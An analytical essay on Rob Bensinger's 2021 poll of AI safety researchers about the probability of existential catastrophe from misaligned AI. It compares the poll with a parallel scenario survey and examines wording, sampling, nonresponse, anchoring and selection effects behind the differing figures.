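Both questions asked for the probability that the future's "overall value" would be "drastically less than it could have been". The safety-research question gave the cause as humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, and the misalignment question gave it as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them "wanted/intended". Neither question set a deadline or mentioned takeoff, so the answers don't show whether respondents expected a fast or gradual takeoff.

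In notes on the safety-research question, Bensinger asked respondents to compare our future with that of a world as similar as possible except for a huge effort on technical safety. He suggested imagining that someone had found a way to run copies of human brains on computers. Ten thousand excellent, well-organised researchers could then work on the problem for what felt to them like 200 years, long before anyone built AGI, and the technology would change nothing else. He told respondents not to compare our future with one in which God handed humanity a perfect program.

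The safety-research question is about how much harm more research could prevent, and the misalignment question about how much harm there will be. If a researcher thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that misaligned AI will ruin the future, and that the 200-year effort would lower this to 25 per cent, the consistent answers are about 15 per cent for safety research and 40 per cent for misalignment. Bensinger included both questions because he expected some people to give different answers for this reason. He had first planned to ask only about safety research, but Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on his draft, proposed adding something like the misalignment question.

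Bensinger sent the poll directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. At OpenAI, FHI, DeepMind, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, he asked a representative to pass it to everyone who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work. He included Open Philanthropy and researchers in strategy and forecasting at Shah's suggestion. The poll went to about 117 people, a count that includes some representatives' estimates. By the time it closed on 26 May, 44 people had replied, or about 38 per cent.

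Respondents could also leave comments, name their employer, and tick boxes to say they had done a lot of technical safety research, a lot of governance or strategy research, or both.

### The answers

Bensinger published the replies on 1 June in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, with a public spreadsheet of every answer. He removed the names and shuffled the order, and said he did not plan to analyse the data himself. One respondent gave ranges (10 to 50 per cent for safety research and 10 to 90 per cent for misalignment). The other 43 gave a single number for each question, and the table shows their answers in per cent. The first two groups are based on type of work and the others on employer, so the same person can appear in both.

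| Group | People | Safety research, mean | Safety research, median | Misalignment, mean | Misalignment, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research only | 26 | 34 | 22.5 | 42 | 35 |
| Governance or strategy only | 10 | 19 | 12 | 32 | 16.5 |
| MIRI | 5 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 13 | 12.5 | 21 | 26 |
| FHI | 10 | 19 | 10 | 27 | 15 |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16 | 17.5 | 35 | 42.5 |
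| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| No employer given | 16 | 33 | 20 | 45 | 35 |
| **Everyone** | **43** | **30** | **20** | **40** | **30** |

Answers on misalignment varied widely around the median of 30 per cent. Thirteen people answered 15 per cent or less, 18 answered 50 per cent or more, and only 12 were in between. The lowest answer was 2 per cent, from someone at OpenAI who gave it despite thinking humans were about 94 per cent likely to build AGI. The highest was 98 per cent, from someone at MIRI.

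The sharpest division was between MIRI and the other organisations. The lowest answer on misalignment from anyone who named MIRI as their employer was 66 per cent, and the highest from anyone who named another employer was 63 per cent. Three people who gave no employer, and who may have worked at MIRI, answered 90 per cent or more. Outside MIRI, one respondent from CHAI or Berkeley and three from FHI answered 50 per cent or more.

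The difference between technical and strategy researchers is less certain than the medians suggest. Six of the ten strategy researchers answered 18 per cent or less on misalignment, and the other four answered 50 per cent or more. If one of the six had answered 50 per cent instead, the group's median would have doubled to about a third, roughly the same as the technical researchers' median.

Of the 43 respondents, 29 gave a higher probability to a catastrophe caused by misalignment than to one caused by too little safety research. Nine gave the same probability to both, and five thought too little research was the more likely cause. Five of the 29 put misalignment at least 30 percentage points higher. These five thought AI might well go wrong in ways that a huge research effort would not fix.

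Many respondents also warned that their numbers were unstable. One person, who had answered 68 and 63 per cent, rounded to the nearest three points but wrote that a few more hours' thought, or a change of mood, could move the answers by tens of points. Another had spent about three minutes on the question, though many days on related ones. The person who gave ranges called this a "conscientious semi-objection" and was more comfortable saying that AI risk was among the most valuable problems anyone could work on. A researcher at OpenAI worried instead that their numbers had hardly moved in two years, and wondered whether they should be looking for evidence that could change them.

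Forum readers mostly expected lower numbers when Bensinger published his method a few days before the results and invited guesses. Five of the six guesses for the median answer on safety research were below the actual 20 per cent. Clarke, whose own survey was about to come out with lower estimates of the total risk, guessed 5 per cent for both medians.

### Was the 2017 prediction right?

Bensinger tested his prediction on the safety-research question, which he considered reasonably close to his original claim. He counted only the 19 people who named one of the five organisations and ticked at least one of the research boxes. None of them named DeepMind, so all 19 came from the other four. Eleven of them, or 58 per cent, gave an answer above 10 per cent, well short of the 80 per cent he had predicted.

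The result depends heavily on whether the threshold is "more than 10 per cent" or "10 per cent or more". Of the 19, 16 (84 per cent) answered 10 per cent or more, including five who answered exactly 10 per cent. The table shows how the count changes with the threshold, the question, and the people included. The technical researchers include one person who ticked both boxes.

| Question and group | More than 10 per cent | 10 per cent or more |
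|---|---|---|
| Safety research, all 19 | 11 (58%) | 16 (84%) |
| Safety research, 15 technical researchers | 10 (67%) | 13 (87%) |
| Misalignment, all 19 | 15 (79%) | 18 (95%) |
| Misalignment, 15 technical researchers | 12 (80%) | 14 (93%) |

Ten per cent was the most common answer to the safety-research question, given by 10 of the 43 respondents, and nobody answered 9, 11, 12 or 13. People like round numbers when they are unsure, so an answer of 10 per cent probably means something like "between 7 and 14". A threshold of exactly 10 therefore splits people whose opinions are almost the same, and rounding determines whether the five who answered 10 per cent count for or against the prediction.

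Bensinger's prediction still missed, because he chose the threshold of "more than 10 per cent" himself, years before he saw the answers, and the prediction should be judged by that threshold. But it missed by less than the gap between 58 and 80 suggests. About four in five of these researchers thought the risk was at least around 10 per cent, and rather fewer thought it was clearly higher.

The safety-research question was also a stricter test than the prediction required. In 2017 Bensinger had written only that researchers would fail to solve a problem and that the future would be worse as a result. Someone who believes alignment is impossible would agree with that but give a low answer to the safety-research question, because even 200 years of research would not help. The misalignment question covers this case, but it also covers catastrophes in which researchers solve the problem and the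 builders of AI ignore the solution, which the 2017 claim left out. One MIRI respondent, who answered 26 per cent for safety research and 66 per cent for misalignment, gave both possibilities as reasons for the gap. Agreement with the 2017 claim was therefore probably between the figures in the two rows for all 19 people, which are 58 and 79 per cent for "more than 10".

Bensinger called 58 per cent "a far cry" from his prediction. He thought the result partly reflected changes in the field since 2017 but also cast doubt on his original claim. He had no answers from 2017 to compare with, so the poll can't show whether the prediction was already wrong when he made it or the field had become less worried since.

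The result also bears on Bensinger's complaint about 80,000 Hours. Eight of the 19 answered 10 per cent or less to the question about safety research, so a large minority of answers were compatible with the organisation's range. But that range covered the next 100 years and the poll had no deadline, so some people who answered 20 per cent might have been inside the range if he had asked about a single century.

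### How respondents read the questions

Comments in the spreadsheet show that respondents interpreted the same wording differently. One was unsure whether "drastically less than it could have been" covered a wonderful future that could have been far more wonderful, or only the destruction of the world. This person compromised by answering 20 per cent to both questions, but would have given a lower figure if only destruction counted.

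What the people deploying AI "wanted" caused more trouble:

- A MIRI respondent asked whether the word referred to people's current values or to the values they would hold after reflection.
- An FHI respondent pointed out that deployers might want bad things, in which case the world could be better off if their AI disobeyed. This person ignored the literal wording and answered 56 per cent, but would have answered 38 on a literal reading.
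- Another respondent, also at MIRI, expected deployers not to care much about safety, but counted the resulting deaths as unintended because at the back of their minds they would still have expected something else. The answer was 96 per cent, or 85 without those cases.
- A strategy researcher at FHI noticed that a future with no advanced AI at all could technically qualify, because humanity might need advanced AI to get close to the best possible future. This person answered 50 per cent, but thought that 15 was nearer the mark on the most plausible narrow reading.

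A fifth respondent, at Open Philanthropy, answered 50 per cent for misalignment. This included cases in which human preferences are so incoherent that any AI would have to shape them into something arbitrary and then satisfy the result. People might be content in that world, although they would have disliked it if they had developed different values. The respondent wondered whether Bensinger meant to include such cases.

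The safety-research question was unclear about what counts as technical research. One Open Philanthropy respondent thought work on deployment was very important but assumed it did not count, and so answered 20 per cent to this question and 50 per cent to the one about misalignment. An OpenAI researcher pictured 10,000 people doing research for 200 years and then handing a blueprint to whoever was building AGI, who might not follow it. This researcher answered 15 per cent, but would have answered about 30 per cent if those 10,000 people had built the system themselves.

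One respondent thought that a massive safety research programme, even one limited to technical work, might also fix failures of cooperation and so help prevent nuclear war and climate change. This is why their answer on safety research, 10 per cent, was higher than their answer on misalignment, 5 per cent. Another respondent doubted that the thought experiment could isolate technical work, because a world that put so much effort into safety would surely put more into governance and ethics too.

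Three respondents said how they would have answered the misalignment question if they had read it differently. Two at FHI would have said 38 and 15 per cent, and one at MIRI would have said 85. Using those answers lowers the mean from 40 per cent to 39 and leaves the median at 30, even though one person's answer changes by 35 points. But most respondents did not say what they would have answered on another reading, and some may not have noticed that there was one. Bensinger also observed that people with high estimates tended to leave more substantial comments, so the comments show more about how pessimists read the questions than about how everyone else did.

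A reader of *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* wondered whether the highest answers came from respondents who had misread the question and estimated how bad things would be if AI were misaligned, instead of how likely misaligned AI was to ruin the future. Someone replied that they knew at least one person in the field who held such a high estimate, but did not know whether that person had taken part. None of the respondents who answered above 90 per cent wrote anything that suggests a misreading, and one explained their answer in a way that fits the question as Bensinger meant it.

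### How large is a "drastic" loss?

A reader called Linch raised a more basic objection. Linch could not tell whether Bensinger meant "drastically less" as a proportion or an absolute amount. The future might contain so many lives that losing a thousandth of its value would be an immense absolute loss, even though the remaining 99.9 per cent would still be a very good outcome.

Bensinger replied that he had written "overall value" because he meant a large relative change, and he thought the poll's title, which mentioned existential risk, made this clear. No respondents or readers of his drafts had said they were confused, although he accepted that someone could misread the phrase without noticing.

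Bensinger and Linch also disagreed about how large a relative loss counts as an existential catastrophe. Bensinger thought that losing 10 per cent of the future's potential would qualify. Linch thought some people would regard getting 90 per cent of it as a success, and suspected that some respondents had a threshold of 30 or 50 per cent in mind. Another reader pointed out that Ord's definition requires most of humanity's potential to be gone, with very little left. After rereading Bostrom, Bensinger decided that Bostrom's definition was close to Ord's and that his own was not standard. He was glad to have left his threshold out of the poll, though he said he would probably give a number if he ran it again.

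The threshold could greatly change a respondent's answer. For example, someone who sees a 20 per cent chance that AI will destroy nearly all of the future's value, and a further 20 per cent chance that it will destroy a third, would answer 20 per cent under Ord's definition and 40 per cent under Bensinger's.

Bensinger argued that the threshold matters little if a failure with AGI almost always means losing at least 98 per cent of the future's value. This argument works well for the kind of catastrophe he pictured, in which machines kill everyone and fill space with something worthless, but less well for gradual losses. In the scenario survey's easy-to-measure goals scenario, for example, humans permanently lose only "some influence" over the future, and it is unclear how much of the future's value they would lose with it. Linch suggested asking respondents about several thresholds, from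 a loss of 1 per cent to 99 per cent, to see whether their answers differed.

### How the numbers travelled

Shah's Alignment Newsletter summarised the poll in June 2021. It gave the two medians, recommended that readers look at the exact questions, and mentioned selection effects and the uncertainty in the comments. Shah called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust". He expected people to misuse them, and asked readers not to link to the poll with the words "experts predict 30% chance of doom from AI".

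PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, included the poll in a list of surveys on its website. It repeated Shah's sentence about the medians of 20 and 30 per cent almost word for word, and his remark that there was "huge variation". It did not mention that 44 of about 117 people had replied, that the results might depend on the wording, or that the respondents might not be typical.

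The list credits the figures to "AI safety researchers" and puts them just below a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers gave a median of 5 per cent to "really bad outcomes (such as human extinction)". The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Bensinger did not ask about extinction, and at least one of his respondents included in their estimate a future in which people were content with preferences that an AI had given them. A reader could easily miss this and conclude that safety researchers thought extinction six times as likely as other AI researchers did.

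Bensinger called the poll a one-off, but about 40 later posts and comments on the two forums where he published it link to the results, the most recent from August 2025. People who cite the poll can truthfully report the typical estimate as 20 per cent (the median for safety research), 30 per cent (the median for misalignment) or 40 per cent (the mean for misalignment). PauseAI left out the mean.

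## Why did two surveys of overlapping groups give different risk figures?

The scenario survey also asked how likely an existential catastrophe due to AI was in total. The median answer was 10 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the risk poll's misalignment question, even though the scenario survey counted more kinds of catastrophe. Differences in who took part could explain most of the gap between the means, but less of the gap between the medians.

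Clarke and colleagues left these totals out of their published summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, but Clarke had given them in a reply to Bensinger in June 2021, a few days before it came out. They had asked respondents for the probability of a catastrophe (1) at any time, (2) within the next 50 years, and (3) if people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality did no further work on AI safety and governance and gave it no more funding. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority, and rationality here means a movement, centred on the forum LessWrong, whose members try to reason better. The table gives the answers in per cent, with the risk poll's for comparison.

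| Question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario survey, at any time | 23 | 10 |
| Scenario survey, within 50 years | 12 | 5 |
| Scenario survey, no further work by these groups | 32 | 25 |
| Risk poll, misalignment | 40 | 30 |
| Risk poll, safety research | 30 | 20 |

The scenario survey's respondents put the total risk below the poll's figure for misalignment alone, even when they imagined these groups doing no further work.

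The gap is larger than the table suggests, because the scenario survey's totals include war, misuse and other causes as well as AI takeover. Its respondents gave takeover about half of the total probability, or roughly 11 of the 23 per cent. That estimate is crude, because people with high totals may have given takeover a larger share, which could raise the figure to 15 per cent or more. Either way, the poll's mean of 40 per cent was more than twice as high.

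Chance is unlikely to explain the whole 17-point difference between the surveys' means. If the standard deviation of the answers was about 30 points in both surveys, the means of samples of 43 and 75 people from the same population would typically differ by about 6 points. A difference of 17 points or more would occur about three times in a thousand.

### Who took part

Clarke pointed out that MIRI was much more heavily represented in the risk poll. Of the 27 poll respondents who named an employer, 5 worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the scenario survey. Removing those five respondents lowers the poll's mean for misalignment from 40 to about 35.

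Some of the 16 people in the poll who gave a single number but no employer may also have worked at MIRI. Bensinger therefore left them out along with the known MIRI staff, which lowered the mean to 27.8 per cent and the median to 26. He still found the result surprisingly high.

Leaving out all 16 respondents who gave no employer probably removes too many people. Their answers were typically far lower than those of people who named MIRI, so most of them probably worked elsewhere. If only the three who answered 90 per cent or more were at MIRI, removing them and the five who named MIRI gives a mean of about 30 per cent. MIRI's larger presence therefore probably accounts for 5 to 10 points of the 17-point difference between the means. The true effect could be a little different, because 32 of the scenario survey's 75 respondents also gave no employer.

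MIRI's respondents have less effect on the medians. Even Bensinger's broadest exclusion lowers the poll's median by only 4 points, leaving it 16 points above the scenario survey's.

Both surveys went to MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, but only the poll went to OpenAI and DeepMind, and only the scenario survey went to independent researchers and eight smaller or less specialised organisations, such as CSER and CSET. Clarke and colleagues looked for people who had taken time to form their own views on existential risk from AI, while Bensinger looked for people who researched long-term AI topics. He guessed that the scenario survey therefore included more people who had carefully estimated the risk but worked mainly in another field, such as biosecurity.

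Including OpenAI's respondents does not help explain the gap, because they were the least worried group in the poll and leaving them out would raise its average. The 16 respondents from FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy gave an average risk estimate of about 30 per cent.

People from the organisations that only Clarke and colleagues invited would therefore have had to be less worried. If a third of the scenario survey's respondents came from FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy and answered as their colleagues did in the poll, the rest would need to average about 19 per cent to give the overall mean of 23, which is quite plausible. But for takeover alone, where the overall mean was 11 per cent, the rest would need to average only about 1 per cent, or 7 per cent if the overall mean was really 15. Prominent safety and governance researchers seem unlikely to have put the risk as low as 1 per cent on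 average.

Clarke and colleagues could check how much it mattered which groups each survey included, since they know where many of their respondents worked. Bensinger said he would be interested in such an analysis, but the published results do not contain one.

### A list or an empty box

In the risk poll, Bensinger asked for a probability, while Clarke and colleagues offered a list of 33 options from 0.0001 per cent to 100 per cent. Fourteen were below 10 per cent, and only two, 95 and 100, were above 90. Bensinger thought so many small options made low answers seem normal to respondents. The small numbers also came first, and on his screen he had to scroll down three pages to reach 65 per cent, though he doubted the order mattered much.

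The missing high options cannot have had much direct effect, because someone who believed 98 per cent could still choose 95 or 100. Any larger effect would have to come from unsure respondents treating an option's position in the list as a hint.

A respondent who would write 30 per cent in an empty box but chose purely by position might go 30 per cent of the way down the list and pick the tenth option, which is 5 per cent. For the median to fall from 30 to 10 per cent, respondents would have had to give position about four times as much weight as their own opinion. With equal weight, the median would have fallen to about 17 or 18 per cent.

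Experiments show that the numbers people see can greatly change estimates of this kind. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a survey of several hundred members of the public. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2 per cent. The researchers then showed the same people eight or ten events with known low probabilities, such as death by lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and the median fell to 1 in 30 million.

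When the researchers removed the lowest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest remaining number. Karger was not sure whether these respondents were bad at judging small probabilities or only trying to convey that the risk was very low.

The experiment changed more than one thing. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* attributed the fall to the use of odds instead of percentages. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) gives this some support, reporting that people generally see a 5 per cent chance as less risky than a 1 in 20 chance. Someone answering in odds might therefore choose a smaller number to express the same small worry. But the scenario survey's list was in percentages, as were almost all the figures people discussed in connection with the poll, so the use of odds probably has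 no bearing on the gap between the survey and the poll.

The researchers had not run the experiment on experts. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought experts were probably less affected because most already held considered views. The reader answered that an effect of six orders of magnitude could shrink a lot and still be very large.

The scenario survey gives some evidence that the list of options did not lead its respondents to give low estimates. The smallest option was 1 in a million, yet the median answer was 10 per cent, so their estimates did not collapse as the public's had. The median rose to 25 per cent when respondents considered a world with no further work by the three groups. If that question used the same list, as seems likely, respondents chose much larger options when they thought the risk was higher.

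A list may also make answers more accurate. In the same interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely a person in the United States was to die of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million, then 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The right answer was about 1 in 50,000. So even if the list lowered the scenario survey's figures, the poll's figures are not necessarily more accurate.

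### The wording and the person asking

Clarke suggested that some respondents might have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, despite the survey's definition. Bensinger had made that mistake himself when he was new to effective altruism, and thought many others did too.

The effect would depend on how many people misread the term and how much of the risk they then left out. If a third of respondents had misread it and halved their answers as a result, the mean would have been about 28 per cent without the mistake instead of 23. But a third is probably too high, because these were prominent researchers who worked on existential risk, and in the same survey they gave a mean of 18 per cent to the easy-to-measure-goals scenario, which need not involve extinction.

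Clarke also thought that "drastically less than it could have been" intuitively sounds more likely than "existential catastrophe", although the two were meant to be nearly the same. A respondent to the scenario survey similarly argued that asking people to compare the future with the best possible one invites high answers, because nobody should expect humanity to arrange the future perfectly. Bensinger replied that he had deliberately avoided comparing the future with its maximum potential, but at least one respondent's comment on the poll showed that his wording could still be read that way.

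Bensinger raised the possibility that his views had influenced the answers. Respondents knew that he thought the risk was high, and many would have known that he worked at MIRI. Some might also have followed his dispute over Carlsmith's estimate.

However, if the risk figures quoted in that dispute had influenced people, they should have lowered the answers. Most of those figures were 10 per cent or less, so someone who started from one of them and adjusted too little would have ended up below the poll's median of 30 per cent.

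Respondents who wanted to please Bensinger, or not to seem complacent to him, would have given higher answers. He removed the names before publishing the results, so he could have seen who gave which answer. But many people still gave low answers, and the OpenAI researcher who answered 2 per cent plainly felt little pressure. Michael Aird, who kept a database of existential risk estimates, accepted that these influences might have played a part but would not have predicted such a large effect.

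### Comparison with named estimates

The poll puzzled Aird because its figures were also higher than most in his database, about the fourth highest of some 15 by his count. He had expected a survey of 44 people to give figures near the middle, especially since many of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations.

The version of the database that Aird (2020) compiled before either survey has figures from Ord, Shah and Christiano, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, the FHI researcher Stuart Armstrong, and James Fodor, who had written a critical review of Ord's book. It also includes a 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong and a survey of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks.

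| Estimate by | Probability | What they estimated | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference (median) | 5% | Extinction from superintelligent AI | 2100 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | 0–10% | Extinction, or a collapse without recovery | 100 years |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 |
| Fodor, 2020 | 0.05% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years |
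| Armstrong, 2014 | 33–50% | Humanity not surviving AI | None |
| Christiano, 2019 | 10% | Share of the future's expected value lost by failing to align AI | None |
| Shah, 2020 | 5% | Existential catastrophe from AI working against humans | None |
| Shlegeris, 2020 | 50% | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | None |

Bensinger suspected that people with high estimates were less likely to publish them, partly because low estimates sound more sober, as he had argued in the dispute over Carlsmith's report. Pessimists might also fear starting a panic or encouraging a race to build AI. With so few published estimates, a few optimists who happened to speak first could have set the tone.

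The respondent who had objected to the wording recognised this in their own behaviour. They had twice unintentionally given lower probabilities than usual when talking to people who might be put off by a forecast that advanced AI would arrive soon. They had also felt uneasy about answering 65 per cent in the scenario survey, because they expected respected members of the movement to say 10 per cent, which was the median.

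Aird objected that if named estimates were too low, anonymous surveys should consistently give higher ones, but three earlier anonymous surveys, including the scenario survey, had all given lower figures than the poll. The respondent replied that the 2008 conference survey was too old to count and that another of the three had covered ordinary machine learning researchers, who reasoned very differently from effective altruists. Only the scenario survey remains as a counterexample, but it is a good one because its respondents were similar to Bensinger's and also answered privately.

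Deadlines may explain part of Aird's puzzle. None of the four estimates with a deadline exceeds 10 per cent. The four without one average about 26 per cent if Armstrong's range counts as 40, which is close to the poll's 28 per cent once MIRI and people without an employer are left out. The scenario survey's respondents also halved their answers when the organisers limited the question to 50 years, which suggests that deadlines matter a good deal, though Aird doubted that they could explain so much.

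Four estimates are too few to prove this, and Shah's and Christiano's cover only some kinds of catastrophe. Aird also warned that the estimates were probably not very independent, because many of the people making them had seen one another's figures. Neither survey's headline question had a deadline, so deadlines can't explain the gap between the two surveys.

### How much of the gap is left

The presence of MIRI and the choice of other organisations could together explain the whole 17-point difference between the means, if people at places like CSER and CSET averaged about 19 per cent. They could not easily explain the larger difference that remains after removing war, misuse and the other risks from the scenario survey's total. Something else must have raised the poll's answers or lowered the survey's, unless the rough estimate for takeover is badly wrong.

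The list is the best candidate to explain the rest of the difference, because it affected every respondent and would have moved the median as well as the mean. Its effect could range from a point or two to most of the gap between the medians. Misreadings of "existential catastrophe" probably account for a few points at most. Nobody can put a useful figure on the influence of Bensinger's known views, but the many low answers suggest it was not large. The explanations also overlap, so their effects do not simply add up. For example, a sample with more uncertain people would also be more sensitive to the list.

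Nobody tested any of these explanations with an experiment. Clarke and colleagues could have given the list to a random half of their respondents and an empty box to the rest, but with about 37 people in each half, chance alone would typically have produced a difference of about 7 points. A better test would have been to ask the people who answered one survey the main question from the other. Comparing each person's two answers would have removed the effect of surveying different organisations.

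## Whom do the answers speak for?

The results describe only the people who replied, 75 of the 135 researchers on Clarke and colleagues' list and 44 of the roughly 117 who received Bensinger's poll. Applying them to AI safety researchers in general assumes that the lists covered the field well and that people who did not reply held similar views to those who did. The lists probably missed some kinds of researcher, and so many people did not reply that their answers could have made the averages very different.

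### Who was on the lists

A sample represents a larger group if everyone in it had a known chance of selection and most of the people selected answered. Election pollsters aim for this by drawing names at random from a list of voters, called a sampling frame. Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so the organisers of both surveys made their own lists and contacted everyone on them.

Clarke and colleagues chose a dozen organisations and looked for prominent researchers there who had taken time to form their own views. In a comment on *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger wrote that the independent researchers on their list were people those organisations had recommended. An independent researcher who knew nobody at FHI or MIRI therefore had little chance of being included. Both surveys would also have missed most people who had studied the arguments, found them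 weak and moved on to other work.

Bensinger's count of recipients is rough. The representative at CHAI gave him a number from memory. The FHI representative deliberately sent the poll to a wide group and thought five to eight recipients might not belong in it. At OpenAI, his contact posted the poll in a chat channel with 85 members, asked people to reply only if they fitted the description, and estimated how many members fitted it.

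If the survey had 107 or 127 recipients instead of 117, the response rate was 41 or 35 per cent instead of 38, which matters little. A bigger concern is that people at OpenAI decided for themselves whether they researched "long-term AI topics". Someone who thought existential risk far-fetched may not have described their work that way, even if it was very similar to a worried colleague's.

### What the missing answers could hide

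The economist Charles Manski is known for treating missing answers cautiously, by assuming nothing about them and working out the most extreme results they allow. In the risk poll, 43 people gave a usable answer on misalignment, with a mean of 40 per cent, and about 74 gave none. The mean for all 117 would be about 15 per cent if those 74 had all answered zero (43 × 40 ÷ 117), and about 78 per cent if they had all answered 100.

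The distance between the two limits always equals the share of people who did not answer, here 63 per cent. A larger survey with the same response rate would have limits just as far apart.

The table gives the limits for several results, in per cent. For the scenario survey it assumes that all 75 respondents answered the question.

| Result | Among respondents | Possible among everyone contacted |
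|---|---|---|
| Risk poll, misalignment, mean | 40 | 15–78 |
| Risk poll, safety research, mean | 30 | 11–74 |
| Risk poll, either median | 30 and 20 | 0–100 |
| Scenario survey, total risk, mean | 23 | 13–57 |
| Scenario survey, people who had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" | 69 | 38–83 |

The replies to the risk poll put no limits on the median answers of all 117 people polled. If those people were ranked by their answers, the median would be the 59th, and 74 of them did not reply. If all 74 would have answered lower than everyone who replied, the 59th person would be one of them. The same is true if all 74 would have answered higher.

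More than half of the 135 people surveyed replied to the scenario survey, so their answers limit where the median for the whole group could lie. That median is the 68th answer in order. If the 60 people who didn't reply would all have given lower answers than any respondent, it is the eighth-lowest answer received, and if they would all have given higher ones, it is the eighth-highest. The true median therefore lies between roughly the 10th and 90th percentiles of the published answers. For the "Superintelligence" scenario, that range covers at least the interquartile range of 5 to 20 per cent.

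The last row of the table is relevant to the question about takeoff. A clear majority of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence", but the share of everyone on the list who had done so could be as low as 38 per cent.

### How different were the people who stayed silent?

These limits are implausibly wide. Reaching them would require everyone who didn't respond to be certain of safety, or all of them to be certain of disaster, and none of the 43 people who gave usable answers on misalignment in the poll were certain of either. Most people who ignore a survey are probably busy or forget about it.

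A more realistic calculation multiplies the share of people who did not answer by the difference between their average view and the respondents'. If nonrespondents to the risk poll would have averaged 10 points lower than respondents, the mean for everyone falls by 0.63 × 10, from 40 per cent to about 34. For the mean to be only 20 per cent, nonrespondents would have to average about 8 per cent. A gap that large is possible, but it would be surprising among colleagues at the same organisations.

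It is unclear whether the people who answered were more or less worried than those who didn't. A worried researcher has more reason to answer a poll about existential risk, but might also dislike publishing frightening numbers. Bensinger suggested that his poll, which was much shorter than the scenario survey, might have attracted people who were busier or less interested in the subject, but it had a lower response rate.

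Bensinger compared the response rates of people who received the poll at different times. Counting only those who named an employer, he found rates of about 30 per cent for people who received it on 3 or 4 May, 29 per cent for 10 May, and 28 per cent for 15 to 17 May. The first group had more than three weeks to reply, and the last had as little as nine days. The similar rates suggest that people didn't fail to answer for lack of time, and that a later deadline would have brought in few extra replies. They don't show that respondents were typical, because the rates could still have been the same if worried people were twice as likely as others to reply in every group.

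Because Bensinger worked at MIRI, he also checked whether his colleagues had been more likely to reply than other recipients. According to *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, about 15 per cent of the recipients worked at MIRI, compared with 19 per cent of the respondents who named an employer. Weighting the MIRI replies at 15 per cent would lower the mean for misalignment among those respondents only slightly, from about 37 to 35. This correction assumes that the five who replied from MIRI were typical of the 17 who worked there.

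### Do worried people choose the field?

Even if every safety researcher answered a survey, the results would not settle how large the risk is, because people choose their work partly based on what they already believe. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a thousand has little reason to spend a career trying to prevent it.

This question came up in the argument that led to the risk poll, after Bensinger complained about the low estimate from 80,000 Hours. Carlsmith replied that he did not think safety researchers at places like MIRI and FHI were in a position comparable to that of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, partly because of "strong selection effects at work". The comparison is also weak because the IPCC assesses a large body of measurements and published studies, while safety researchers in 2021 relied largely on a few books and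 many blog posts.

Bensinger accepted that a careers organisation could reasonably conclude that a whole field was confused, but thought it should argue this openly. Another commenter replied that one can discount a field's estimates without thinking its members are confused, because people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to join the field.

The table shows how strong this effect could be for 1,000 hypothetical people who have all considered the risk from AI, and whose chance of joining the field depends on their estimate of it.

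| Estimate of the risk | People | Share who join the field | Number who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| 5% | 400 | 2% | 8 |
| 10% | 150 | 10% | 15 |
| 40% | 50 | 40% | 20 |

In this invented example, the mean estimate of all 1,000 people is about 6 per cent and the median is 5. Among the 47 who join the field, the mean is 21 per cent and the median is 10, close to the scenario survey's 23 and 10. The example shows that researchers could give answers like the survey's even if nobody had changed their mind after joining the field and most people who had considered the question thought the risk was much smaller.

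The commenter who pointed out this effect added that it was not fully clear which way to correct for it. If people's estimates differ only because of random error, those who overestimate the risk are more likely to join the field, and the field's figure is too high. But if people differ in how they form their beliefs, the field's figure could be more accurate. For instance, the 50 people who put the risk at 40 per cent might have studied the arguments for months while the other 950 answered off the top of their heads, and the whole group's low average would then be misleading.

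Grace and colleagues found that machine learning researchers who had thought more about the risks of AI gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. This doesn't show whether thinking about the risk makes people worry or worrying makes them think about it. It would help to follow people from before they first studied the arguments, including those who lost interest, because a survey of the field would miss anyone who became less worried and left.

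### How many independent opinions?

Safety researchers read the same authors, work in the same few buildings and know one another's estimates. The most prominent also influence the rest, as Clarke and colleagues expected. This influence does not make the 75 answers a worse record of what researchers thought in 2020, but it does mean they are not 75 independent pieces of evidence about the risk.

Averaging many people's answers helps less when their errors are correlated. If *n* people's errors have an average correlation of *r*, their average is about as accurate as that of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With 75 people and a correlation of 0.1, that is about nine. Doubling the survey to 150 people would raise it only to a little over nine, and with a correlation of 0.3 the original 75 are equivalent to about three. Nobody has measured the correlation for safety researchers,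 and nobody can until it is clear how large the risk was.

Respondents to both surveys disagreed widely, but they could still share errors. Researchers who disagree about which scenario is most likely may all have learned to think about AI from the same few texts, and if those texts leave out a strong reason for optimism or pessimism, everyone's estimates will be off in the same direction. The disagreement does show that they were not simply copying one another.

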